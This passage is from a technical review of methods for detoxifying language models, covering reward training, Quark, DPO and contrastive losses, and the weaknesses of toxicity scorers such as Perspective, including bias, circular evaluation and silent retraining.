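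The toxicity rate exaggerates the difference in improvement between non-toxic and toxic prompts. It fell by 45% on non-toxic prompts and by only 17% on toxic ones, but the rate greatly understates improvement when it is near 100%. If all the prompts in a group were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 2.8% to 1.3% on non-toxic prompts and from 8.8% to 5.4% on toxic ones, reductions of 54% and 39%.

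Wang and colleagues also compared models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Before detoxification, the toxicity rate was between 57% and 59% at every size, and they concluded that toxicity comes from the training data. But larger models were harder to detoxify. Training on self-generated text cut toxic outputs by 37% in a model with about 8 billion parameters but by only 27% in the largest. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) found that language models write significantly more toxic text than one would expect from their training corpus, so halving the toxic share of a corpus might not halve the model's toxicity.

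### Rewriting text instead of deleting it

Deleting toxic text also removes the subjects it discusses. *Detoxification for LLM* rewrites the text instead. A language model paraphrases each toxic passage under instructions to preserve its meaning, while a small second model, fine-tuned on the toxic passages, runs alongside it. At each step, the method lowers the scores of tokens that the second model favours more than the rewriting model does, with larger reductions when the two models disagree more. The method produces several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

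Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on a rewritten collection of hate speech lowered its toxicity rate from 42% to 18% and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. A perfectly trained model would reproduce the distribution of the rewrites, including the rewriting model's style, and that distribution may not be close to the original model's. Rewriting keeps sentences about race or religion in the data, but it still provides no examples of a hostile opening continued politely.

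The paper presents the method as a way to remove toxicity from pretraining data, but the experiments only fine-tune models already pretrained on ordinary web text. The same classifier, Detoxify, also selects the rewrites and scores the trained models, so some of the measured improvement may be specific to that classifier.

*UniDetox* (2025) generates detoxifying text with GPT-2 XL and trains other models on it without model-specific adjustments. It reduced toxicity more than any other method in the comparison on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. But training on ordinary, unfiltered samples from GPT-2 XL also made these models less toxic. Some of the benefit of "clean" text may therefore come from training on any text by another model, so a study of filtering needs unfiltered text of the same kind as a control.

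### Rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains on the classifier's score directly. The model writes an output, the classifier returns a reward $r(x,y)$, such as one minus the toxicity score, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

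Training with rewards makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward. Practical algorithms first subtract a typical reward, so that outputs with below-average rewards become less likely. The classifier can remain a black box because training uses only its score. Filtering discards bad samples, but this method lets the model learn from them, and the model can also learn from toxic prompts.

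The expected reward is a weighted average, so maximizing it puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If one reply scores 0.99 and every other reply scores less, the ideal model always gives that reply. Khalifa and colleagues describe how earlier researchers met this problem in practice, when training raised the average reward but the text became less coherent and fluent. The usual remedy is a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. With this penalty, the ideal model is the original model $p_0$ reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

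Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on $\beta$ and on the kind of reward. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a remark. The classifier gives "Thank you" a reward of 0.99, "I disagree" 0.95 and an insult 0.10. A pass-or-fail oracle gives them 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the ideal result of training:

| Reward | $\beta$ | "Thank you" | "I disagree" | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
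| Original model | – | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Classifier score | 1 | 12.5% | 72.1% | 15.4% |
| Classifier score | 0.1 | 19.9% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Classifier score | 0.01 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Pass or fail | 0.1 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Pass or fail | 0.01 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.0% |

With $\beta = 1$ the model still sometimes produces the insult, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it nearly always says "Thank you". It collapses onto this reply because $\beta$ is small compared with the 0.04 difference in reward between two acceptable replies, a difference that is probably not meaningful. A pass-or-fail reward gives acceptable replies the same score, so they keep their original proportions of one to six at any positive $\beta$. Without a KL penalty, however, every mixture of acceptable replies earns the same pass-or-fail reward, so nothing in the objective prevents the model from collapsing onto any one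 of them.

The KL penalty discourages the model from producing text that the original model would almost never write. It offers less protection against the classifier's mistakes on ordinary text. If the classifier gives high scores to politely veiled contempt, and the original model writes such text fairly often, training will make it more common while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

### Quark and its reward bands

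Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced the policy gradient with ordinary language modelling. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, and the classifier's scores go into a pool with those of all earlier samples.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five bands of equal size, each with its own marker.
3. The model trains on samples from all five bands, with the band's marker in front of the prompt, and pays a KL penalty for departing from the original model.

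Quark always generates new samples with the marker of the best band, and prompts carry the same marker when the finished model is in use. Gehman and colleagues had tried a simpler version with two markers, one for toxic documents and one for non-toxic documents, but they trained on a fixed corpus, whereas Quark keeps adding samples from the model as it improves.

After one round of perfect training with no KL penalty, the model given the best marker would match the original model conditioned on scoring in the cleanest fifth. The threshold then rises each round as cleaner samples enter the pool. Quark therefore only favors cleaner text, with no $\delta$, and its final pass rate depends on the KL penalty and the number of rounds. Because Quark sorts samples from all prompts together, the hardest prompts may have few samples in the best band, leaving the model little to learn from on those prompts.

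Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Perspective's score as the reward. They compared Quark with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, again with a KL penalty. The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations for each. They measured the output's perplexity with a larger model, GPT2-XL.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity of output |
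|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| Extra pretraining on clean text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Both reward methods reduced toxicity far more than training on clean text did, and the difference between them is small. In pairwise comparisons, raters found Quark's output less toxic 12% of the time and PPO's less toxic another 12%. The Quark paper nevertheless reports that raters judged Quark less toxic than every other method. Raters did favour Quark on story prompts, which neither method had trained on, judging its output less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%.

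Quark also trains the model to write toxic text when given the marker for the worst band. Anyone who can put that marker in front of a prompt could presumably get the model to produce such text.

### Fitting the target by weighted sampling

Reward training's only fixed target is the balance between reward and penalty. Distributional policy gradient, Khalifa and colleagues' method, instead trains the model to match the distribution that meets the stated constraints while staying as close as possible to the original model's distribution. It is the only method here that can require a chosen pass rate.

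The target has the form $P(y)/Z$. The numerator $P(y)$ is easy to compute for any given text, but the normalising constant $Z$ is unknown and nobody can sample from the target directly. The method therefore samples from some other model $g$ and corrects for the difference with a weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{P(y)}{g(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The weight replaces the reward in the policy gradient and prevents collapse in a way that a reward can't. Suppose the target is the original model without the insult, so $P$ is 0.1 for "Thank you" and 0.6 for "I disagree". If the sampling model has drifted and writes "Thank you" 90% of the time and "I disagree" 10% of the time, each copy of "Thank you" gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and each copy of "I disagree" gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The rare reply counts 54 times as much per copy,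 which restores the target proportions of one to six. A pass-or-fail reward would give both replies the same weight and would not correct the imbalance.

The sampling model $g$ starts as the original model. When every output has to pass, the weight is then 1 for a passing text and 0 for a failing one, so the update is the same as training on the model's own filtered samples. Wang and colleagues' method is therefore close to a first round of distributional policy gradient. Khalifa and colleagues also replace $g$ with the newly trained model whenever that model is closer to the target, which gives more useful samples when passing texts are rare.

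This version treats the model as a single distribution over texts, without prompts. In detoxification, each prompt has its own normalising constant and, for $\delta$ below 1, its own exponent, so the method would need to estimate these for every prompt.

### Preference pairs and the missing $\delta$

When developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, for detoxification, each training example has one prompt $x$, a non-toxic continuation $y^+$ and a toxic continuation $y^-$. A developer can sample several continuations of a prompt, score them, and pair a clean one with a toxic one. The loss for a pair is

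$$L_{DPO} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal model is proportional to $p_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, so the reward must equal $\beta \ln(p_\theta/p_0)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under a standard model of choice, a judge prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$. Both continuations share a prompt, so the constant cancels, leaving the loss above. With perfect training on enough pairs, DPO therefore reaches the same kind of reweighted distribution as reinforcement learning, for whatever reward would explain the judges' choices.

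The loss contains no $\delta$ or equivalent term. If judges prefer the clean continuation 90% of the time, ideal training stops when $\sigma$ is 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the clean text's probability to the toxic text's must by then have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If a classifier labels the pairs and the clean text always wins, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart for as long as it runs. The final pass rate depends on $\beta$, the noise in the labels and when the developer stops training.

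Nor does a given value of the loss imply a particular pass rate. Suppose the original model gives both $y^+$ and $y^-$ a probability of 0.2, and half of its other outputs are toxic:

| Model | $y^+$ | $y^-$ | Other outputs | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 50% |
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.626 | 65% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.875 | 0.626 | 54% |

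Models A and B have the same loss because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations. Model B makes both continuations less likely and moves the probability to outputs outside the pair. A varied set of pairs reduces this problem, since an output missing from one pair can appear in another.

### English pairs and other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether English pairs alone would reduce toxicity in other languages. There was reason for doubt, because earlier studies had found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions carries over poorly. They applied DPO to 24,576 English pairs and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. They then tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, with 25 continuations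 per prompt. The figures are averages over the languages:

| Model | Toxicity rate before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

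Toxicity fell substantially in every model, but the text became somewhat less fluent. The larger models' text also became less varied. In Aya-23, for example, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.78 to 0.66. The larger models improved less, but their size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues think the likely explanation is that they retrained all the weights of the two smallest models, but in the others trained only small added matrices with less than 2% of the parameters.

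Transfer varied by language, and in mGPT toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues could predict the transfer to a language from how well the model matched sentences in that language with their English translations. Transfer should therefore be weakest in languages that a model has barely learned, but the experiment couldn't test this properly because it covered only languages that Perspective supports, which tend to be widely spoken.

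Dan and colleagues similarly report in their 2026 survey that transfer varies with the resources available for a language and with how closely the model's representations of different languages align. Their survey also shows that transfer can do harm. In one study from 2025, fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in a single language made models unsafe in other languages. In another, teaching a model a new language with harmless data made it less likely to refuse. A developer who adapts a detoxified model to one language therefore has to retest it in all its languages.

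### Hard negatives

How useful a pair is depends on how the two texts differ. If the clean text is about gardening and the toxic one is about immigrants, a model can tell them apart by subject and may learn to avoid the subject of immigrants. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) therefore uses hard negatives, which are toxic texts with nearly the same meaning as the clean ones. One example pairs a sentence calling an essay garbage with another saying the essay should be improved.

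They make these texts by asking an uncensored model, Vicuna-13B, to paraphrase each clean sentence several times, both neutrally and in a very toxic way. Let $\phi(y)$ be the perplexity that the model in training gives to a sentence, and let $c$ be the average perplexity of the clean paraphrases. Training then maximises the logarithm of

$$J = \frac{\sum_{\text{clean}} e^{-|\phi(y) - c|}}{\sum_{\text{clean}} e^{-|\phi(y) - c|} + a \sum_{\text{toxic}} e^{-|\phi(y) - c|}}$$

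where $a$ is a weight close to 1. (The paper also includes a temperature, but in the printed formula it cancels.) The score is high when the clean paraphrases all have about the same perplexity and the toxic ones have a very different perplexity.

The loss can fall whether the perplexity of toxic sentences moves above or below that of non-toxic ones. With $a = 1$, take two non-toxic paraphrases with perplexities of 8 and 10, so that $c$ is 9, and a toxic one with a perplexity of 10. The loss, $-\ln J$, is 0.41. It falls to 0.009 if the toxic sentence's perplexity moves to either 14 or 4, although a move to 4 would make the toxic sentence more likely. Many different models would minimise this loss, and unlike DPO's loss, it has no term that refers to the original model. In the experiments, the perplexities did move in the intended direction. For Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 5.04 to 7.94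 on toxic sentences and from 3.03 to 3.59 on non-toxic ones.

Klein and Nabi tested the models on toxic prompts, with a separate classifier judging the continuations. They also measured how similar each continuation was to its prompt, in order to detect irrelevant or meaningless replies:

| Model | Toxic before | After | Similarity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
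| Llama-2-7B | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Falcon-7B | 58.9% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The result for Llama-2 is less impressive than it looks. The untreated model often repeated the toxic prompt, which explains both its high toxicity and its high similarity. After training, its similarity fell below 0.3, which the paper associates with degenerate text.

Two further experiments with Mistral-7B show why the method needs both kinds of text. Training only on the clean paraphrases nearly doubled the model's toxicity, from 33.1% to 65.1%, because the model copied more of the prompt. This is direct evidence that clean training text doesn't teach a model how to respond to toxic prompts. When the model was trained only to avoid the toxic paraphrases, its toxicity fell to zero, but it wrote only strings of single characters.

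The complete method had little effect on other tasks, changing Mistral-7B's accuracy by at most three percentage points on any of ten benchmarks. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 71% to 68%. The grade-school mathematics score fell from 35% to 34%. Klein and Nabi also report small losses for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, but their benchmark table doesn't include the untreated version of that model for comparison.

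### Do rewards work better than pairs?

Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral-7B with three rival methods, including SimPO, a preference method that resembles DPO but doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Training time, relative |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 33.1% | – |
| SimPO | 28.3 ± 2.9% | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9 ± 3.7% | 4.0 |
| DPO | 7.4 ± 3.0% | 2.3 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3 ± 1.0% | 1.0 |

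In this comparison DPO, which trains on preference pairs, left about half as many toxic continuations as PPO, which trains on a reward. This counts against the claim by Meng and colleagues that a direct toxicity reward is much more effective than pairs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs of each method, the difference of 6.6 percentage points between DPO and PPO is about three standard errors, while contrastive perplexity's lead over DPO is only about two.

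The result weakens the claim but does not refute it. Meng and colleagues rewarded the model with the same scorer that they used in the test, while PPO's reward here came from a different hate-speech classifier. A reward that matches the test should do better. They also have a sound argument, since a pair records only which text is cleaner, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 count the same as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. But the extra detail in a score is useful only if it is meaningful, and small score differences between acceptable texts led to the collapse onto "Thank you".

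The two methods that learn from pairs alone also differ by 21 points, far more than DPO and PPO do. The choice of loss and its settings therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between scores and pairs. A fair test of the claim would use one scorer to provide the rewards, label the pairs and evaluate the results, and a second, independent scorer to check for overfitting to the first.

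The comparison omits the constrained fine-tuning of Meng and colleagues. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and newer work also uses old models. In 2026, *Detoxification for LLM* trained GPT2-XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. These rankings may therefore not hold for current open models, which usually go through extensive safety training before release.

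## What a toxicity score measures

Every method described so far uses a scorer to identify toxic outputs. A model that reached $q^*$ would produce only outputs that the scorer rates as non-toxic, but whether people would also find them acceptable depends on how often their judgments match the scorer's.

### Toxicity, hate speech, profanity and harm

Perspective's toxicity score measures rudeness that could drive people out of a discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, among others. Profanity depends only on vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish hate speech as speech that targets people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity. Harmfulness concerns consequences, and a text can be harmful without being rude, as when a polite reply recommends a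 dangerous dose of a medicine.

These properties often occur separately. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" is profane and friendly. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Perspective scored it at 0.83, although every human rater found it not at all toxic. Three invented cases are harder:

| Text | Wording | Meaning | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
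| A gay man greets his friends as "my favourite queers" | Reclaimed slur | Affectionate | Scorer rejects it |
| "He called her a parasite for being a refugee, and it was disgusting" | Insult and a group | Condemns abuse | Scorer rejects it |
| "People from there are charming, but happier when others do the thinking" | Polite | Demeans a group | Scorer passes it |

Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often, labels replies to hate speech as hateful, and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. Perspective receives only the text, with no information about who is speaking or to whom.

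Welbl and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a language model can't safely use reclaimed slurs the way a member of the targeted group can, because it has no identity. They accept that some applications are exceptions, and writing dialogue for novels might be one.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for raters let them apply the label for either reason. Toxic comments also may not drive people away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) removed toxic content from social media feeds and found that people then spent less time there, so some of that content had been holding their attention.

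### What a score of 0.8 means

Three to ten crowd workers rated each comment in Perspective's training data, and the comment's label was the share who called it toxic, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, interprets the score the same way, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) repeats this interpretation.

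A toxicity score predicts readers' opinions of a text, not the chance that the text will hurt anyone. It doesn't measure severity either, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only its target understands.

Researchers disagree about whether the score is accurate even as a prediction. Gehman and colleagues call it calibrated, meaning that about 80% of texts that score 0.8 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues deny this, because Perspective's developers normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless.

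Both positions can be partly right, because calibration depends on the mix of texts. In a set that is half toxic, a calibrated score of 0.8 means a toxic text is four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. Suppose only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same. The odds that an output with this score is toxic are then $0.05 \times 4$ to $0.95$, a probability of about 17%.

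*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found similar evidence by comparing Perspective scores with human ratings. It sorted comments into ten bands by score. Toxic comments were more common in the higher bands but never outnumbered benign ones, even among scores of 0.9 and above. Part of the gap between scores and ratings comes from the study's stricter standard, which counted a comment as toxic only if the median rater found it at least moderately toxic. Raters also disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

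The choice of threshold matters as much as the score. Meng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1. When Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, a large web corpus, 43% of the documents scored above 0.1, while only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more. Whole documents are longer than 32-token continuations, so the shares for model outputs will differ, but a 0.1 threshold evidently rejects a lot of ordinary prose.

Length can also affect the score because, as Hartmann and colleagues report, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Short continuations fit within it, but completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 524 characters in the multilingual test by Jain and colleagues, so Perspective may not have scored the ends of many of them.

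### The case against training on a scorer

The main objection to training against a scorer has four premises:

1. Training makes the model agree with the scorer. The constraint contains $C(x,y)$ and no separate term for the intended criterion, so it treats any two texts with the same verdict alike.
2. The scorer makes errors in both directions, passing some toxic text and rejecting some harmless text.
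3. The errors follow patterns. Random errors would mostly add noise to training, but a model can learn that texts about a certain group tend to fail.
4. The test uses the same scorer, or another one with the same errors.

A model can get a perfect test result while still writing toxic text that the scorer misses and avoiding harmless text that the scorer flags as toxic.

Suppose that 7% of a model's outputs are overtly toxic and the scorer flags all of them. Another 3% are covertly toxic, and it flags none. Harmless mentions of an identity group make up 5%, of which it flags 2 percentage points. The remaining 85% is other harmless text. At $\delta = 1$ the target distribution drops the flagged 9% and divides everything else by 0.91:

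| Output | Original model | Flagged | After perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly toxic | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Covertly toxic | 3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Harmless mention of the group | 5% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Other harmless text | 85% | 0% | 93.4% |
| **Measured toxicity** | 9% | – | 0% |
| **Actual toxicity** | 10% | – | 3.3% |

Measured toxicity falls to zero, but actual toxicity falls by only two thirds. Covert toxicity becomes slightly more common, and a third of the harmless mentions disappear. A two-thirds reduction is still large, so the objection doesn't show that training on a scorer is useless.

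A stricter threshold misses less toxicity but flags more harmless text. Suppose it also catches 1 point of the covert toxicity but flags 4 of the 5 points of harmless mentions. Perfect enforcement then leaves 2.3% of outputs covertly toxic and only 1.1% that mention the group. Measured toxicity is zero under both thresholds, so a developer can't use it to choose between them.

The least certain premise is that training makes the model agree with the scorer, because this is exactly true only for $q^*$. A real network generalises from its examples. If it represents overt and covert contempt in similar ways, learning to avoid overt contempt may also reduce covert contempt. But it might instead learn that contempt is acceptable when worded politely. The objection therefore shows that training isn't guaranteed to reduce covert contempt, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested.

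For each dataset, Meng and colleagues used the same scorer to label the training samples and grade the results. For RealToxicityPrompts, that scorer was Perspective. For ToxiGen, it was the classifier released with the dataset, a version of the general-purpose text encoder RoBERTa. ToxiGen contains almost no swearing, so its classifier should catch some of the polite abuse that Perspective misses. Training against one scorer and testing with the other would have been an easy check, but they report no such result. Their method's lead over its rivals on each dataset therefore shows only that its outputs were less toxic according to that dataset's scorer.

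### Lost coverage of minority groups

Two studies in 2021 found that real models show the pattern in the example. Welbl and colleagues removed documents with high Perspective scores from C4 and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting versions. They also filtered outputs with a separate classifier and steered the model during generation. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, and their average ratings roughly tracked the automatic scores.

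After the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 were false positives. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered corpus, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The example reproduces this effect if training removes toxic text more easily than harmless flagged text. Before training, 2 of the 9 percentage points of flagged text are harmless, so false positives make up 22% of it. If training removes 95% of the toxic text and half of the harmless flagged text, 0.35 points of toxic text and 1 point of harmless text remain. False positives then make up 74% of the flagged text, and reducing the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

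Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text about different groups. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss per token on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but after filtering, the loss was higher for actresses. Of the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

The scorer also gave a misleading picture of dialect. They prompted models with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English, their term for the dialect they compared it with:

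| Model | Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Toxicity rate, Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered | Toxicity rate, Perspective | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered | Average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the continuations of African-American English as clearly more toxic both before and after filtering. Human raters found no clear difference, but with only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

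*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested detoxified versions of GPT-2 on harmless tweets. One method, which steers the model's internal activations, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English but 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. With another, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second model, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English at first and almost 400 times at the strongest detoxification setting. Crowd workers found that every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

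Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also names minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate those names with toxicity. Only one of their four methods was fine-tuning. All four used online comments as training data but were tested on tweets, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of the overall loss of quality to this mismatch. The extreme ratio of 400 comes from a setting that had already badly damaged the model, so it is weak evidence about moderate detoxification.

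Perplexity can also understate lost coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts each text with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most $-\ln \epsilon / n$ per token. A filter that discarded 99 of every 100 texts about actresses would add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token text, which is easy to overlook when the starting loss is about 3.4.

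### Later evidence on bias

*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites Perspective's own tests as evidence that the scorer is unbiased. The tests used sentences that differ only in the group they name, and the AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every group. The AUC is the probability that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random harmless one.

A high AUC within each group doesn't establish that. If naming a group added 0.3 to a sentence's score, toxic sentences about that group would still rank above harmless ones, so the AUC would stay the same, but many more harmless sentences would cross a fixed threshold. Slides by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, show that a naively trained model gave 0.82 to a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival. Jigsaw published such failures and ran a public competition to correct them, which Hartmann and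 colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

The later studies in their review still found bias, some of it in the opposite direction. Perspective missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, so these groups lost harmless text and got less protection from abuse. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

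Jigsaw's research, as listed by Perspective API, found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. But Jigsaw didn't publish who rated Perspective's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a given bias came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

Most of this later evidence is about the scorer, not models trained using its scores. It shows that the errors behind the 2021 results persisted, but not how much coverage a newer model would lose. In 2026, Dan and colleagues still listed the suppression of dialect and identity-related expression as an open problem.

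### Silent retraining and closure

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. If the same scorer is used for both, the evaluation can't reveal the scorer's mistakes. A filter that wrongly removes African-American English produces a model that writes less of it, and that model then gets a better toxicity score.

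Perspective also changed without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and her colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although its outputs were the same.

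A researcher who compared GPT-3's old figure with a new model's result from the newer version of the scorer would have seen an improvement of 0.13 that came only from the scorer update. The update also affected HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. Rescoring the outputs of all 37 models on the same date changed the ranking, moving one model from 34th place to 23rd.

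Pozzobon recommends that researchers publish their outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore earlier outputs before comparing them with new ones. Rescoring will be possible only until Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026, and the API already stopped handling requests for larger quotas in February. After the shutdown, published scores will remain valid as records of what one version returned, as will comparisons within a paper that scored everything at once. But nobody will be able to check those scores or add a new model to an old ranking on the same scale.

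To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers can use them to measure how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, to study Perspective's biases, and to compare the 2026 scores with older scores of the same texts. They could also train a classifier to predict Perspective's scores, although it would reproduce many of Perspective's errors and make new ones on unfamiliar text.

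The archive can't supply scores for the outputs of future models or recover earlier versions of the scorer. Perspective never exposed a version number, so the archive records the time of each query instead. It also contains identifiers rather than texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

### Possible remedies

The most direct way to address circular evaluation is to train with one scorer and test with another. Welbl and colleagues, for example, filtered outputs with their own classifier and tested them with Perspective. In the four-group example, a second scorer that catches a third of the covert toxicity would give a score of 1.1% after training instead of zero, but one that misses the same toxicity as the first would still give zero.

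It is hard to tell how independent two scorers are, because their scores can correlate either because both respond to real abuse, as good scorers should, or because both make the same mistakes. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that on a set of tweets Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool, but these figures don't separate the two causes. Detoxify was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it probably shares many of Perspective's mistakes. The 2026 papers that score with Detoxify have therefore replaced Perspective without gaining much independence from it.

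Open classifiers solve the problem of unannounced changes, because anyone can keep a fixed copy and use it to rescore old outputs. They aren't necessarily more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, Detoxify may score profanity highly regardless of intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. They conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version for every result and a clear statement of what it measures.

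A language model acting as judge can follow a written policy, for example that quoting abuse to condemn it is acceptable, and can take the surrounding conversation into account. In principle, it could therefore handle all three hard cases. But whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic, and a small change in wording can change the results. Dan and colleagues report that such judges generalise well but are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with local norms in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the judge's settings and system prompt. Using the same judge to provide the training labels would bring back the circularity.

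Human ratings come closest to the intended criterion, but they are expensive, expose raters to abusive text, and vary from person to person. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49. Averaging the ratings can also hide real differences between groups of raters, such as speakers of a dialect and people who don't know it.

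The choice of outputs to rate also affects which errors the ratings reveal. Welbl and colleagues rated 300 samples per setting and deliberately included many with high scores, then weighted the results to compensate. This works well for finding false positives but poorly for finding covert toxicity, which by definition scores low. After perfect enforcement in the example, 300 random outputs would include about ten covertly toxic ones, enough to show that the true rate isn't zero but too few to compare similar methods.

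Lost coverage takes less work to detect, because a developer can count how often a model mentions each group before and after training without any ratings. In the example, 5,000 outputs from each model would contain about 250 mentions before training and 165 after, a difference far too large to be chance. Raters would then need to read only those mentions to check whether the missing ones were abusive or harmless.

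## What detoxification costs in fluency and task performance
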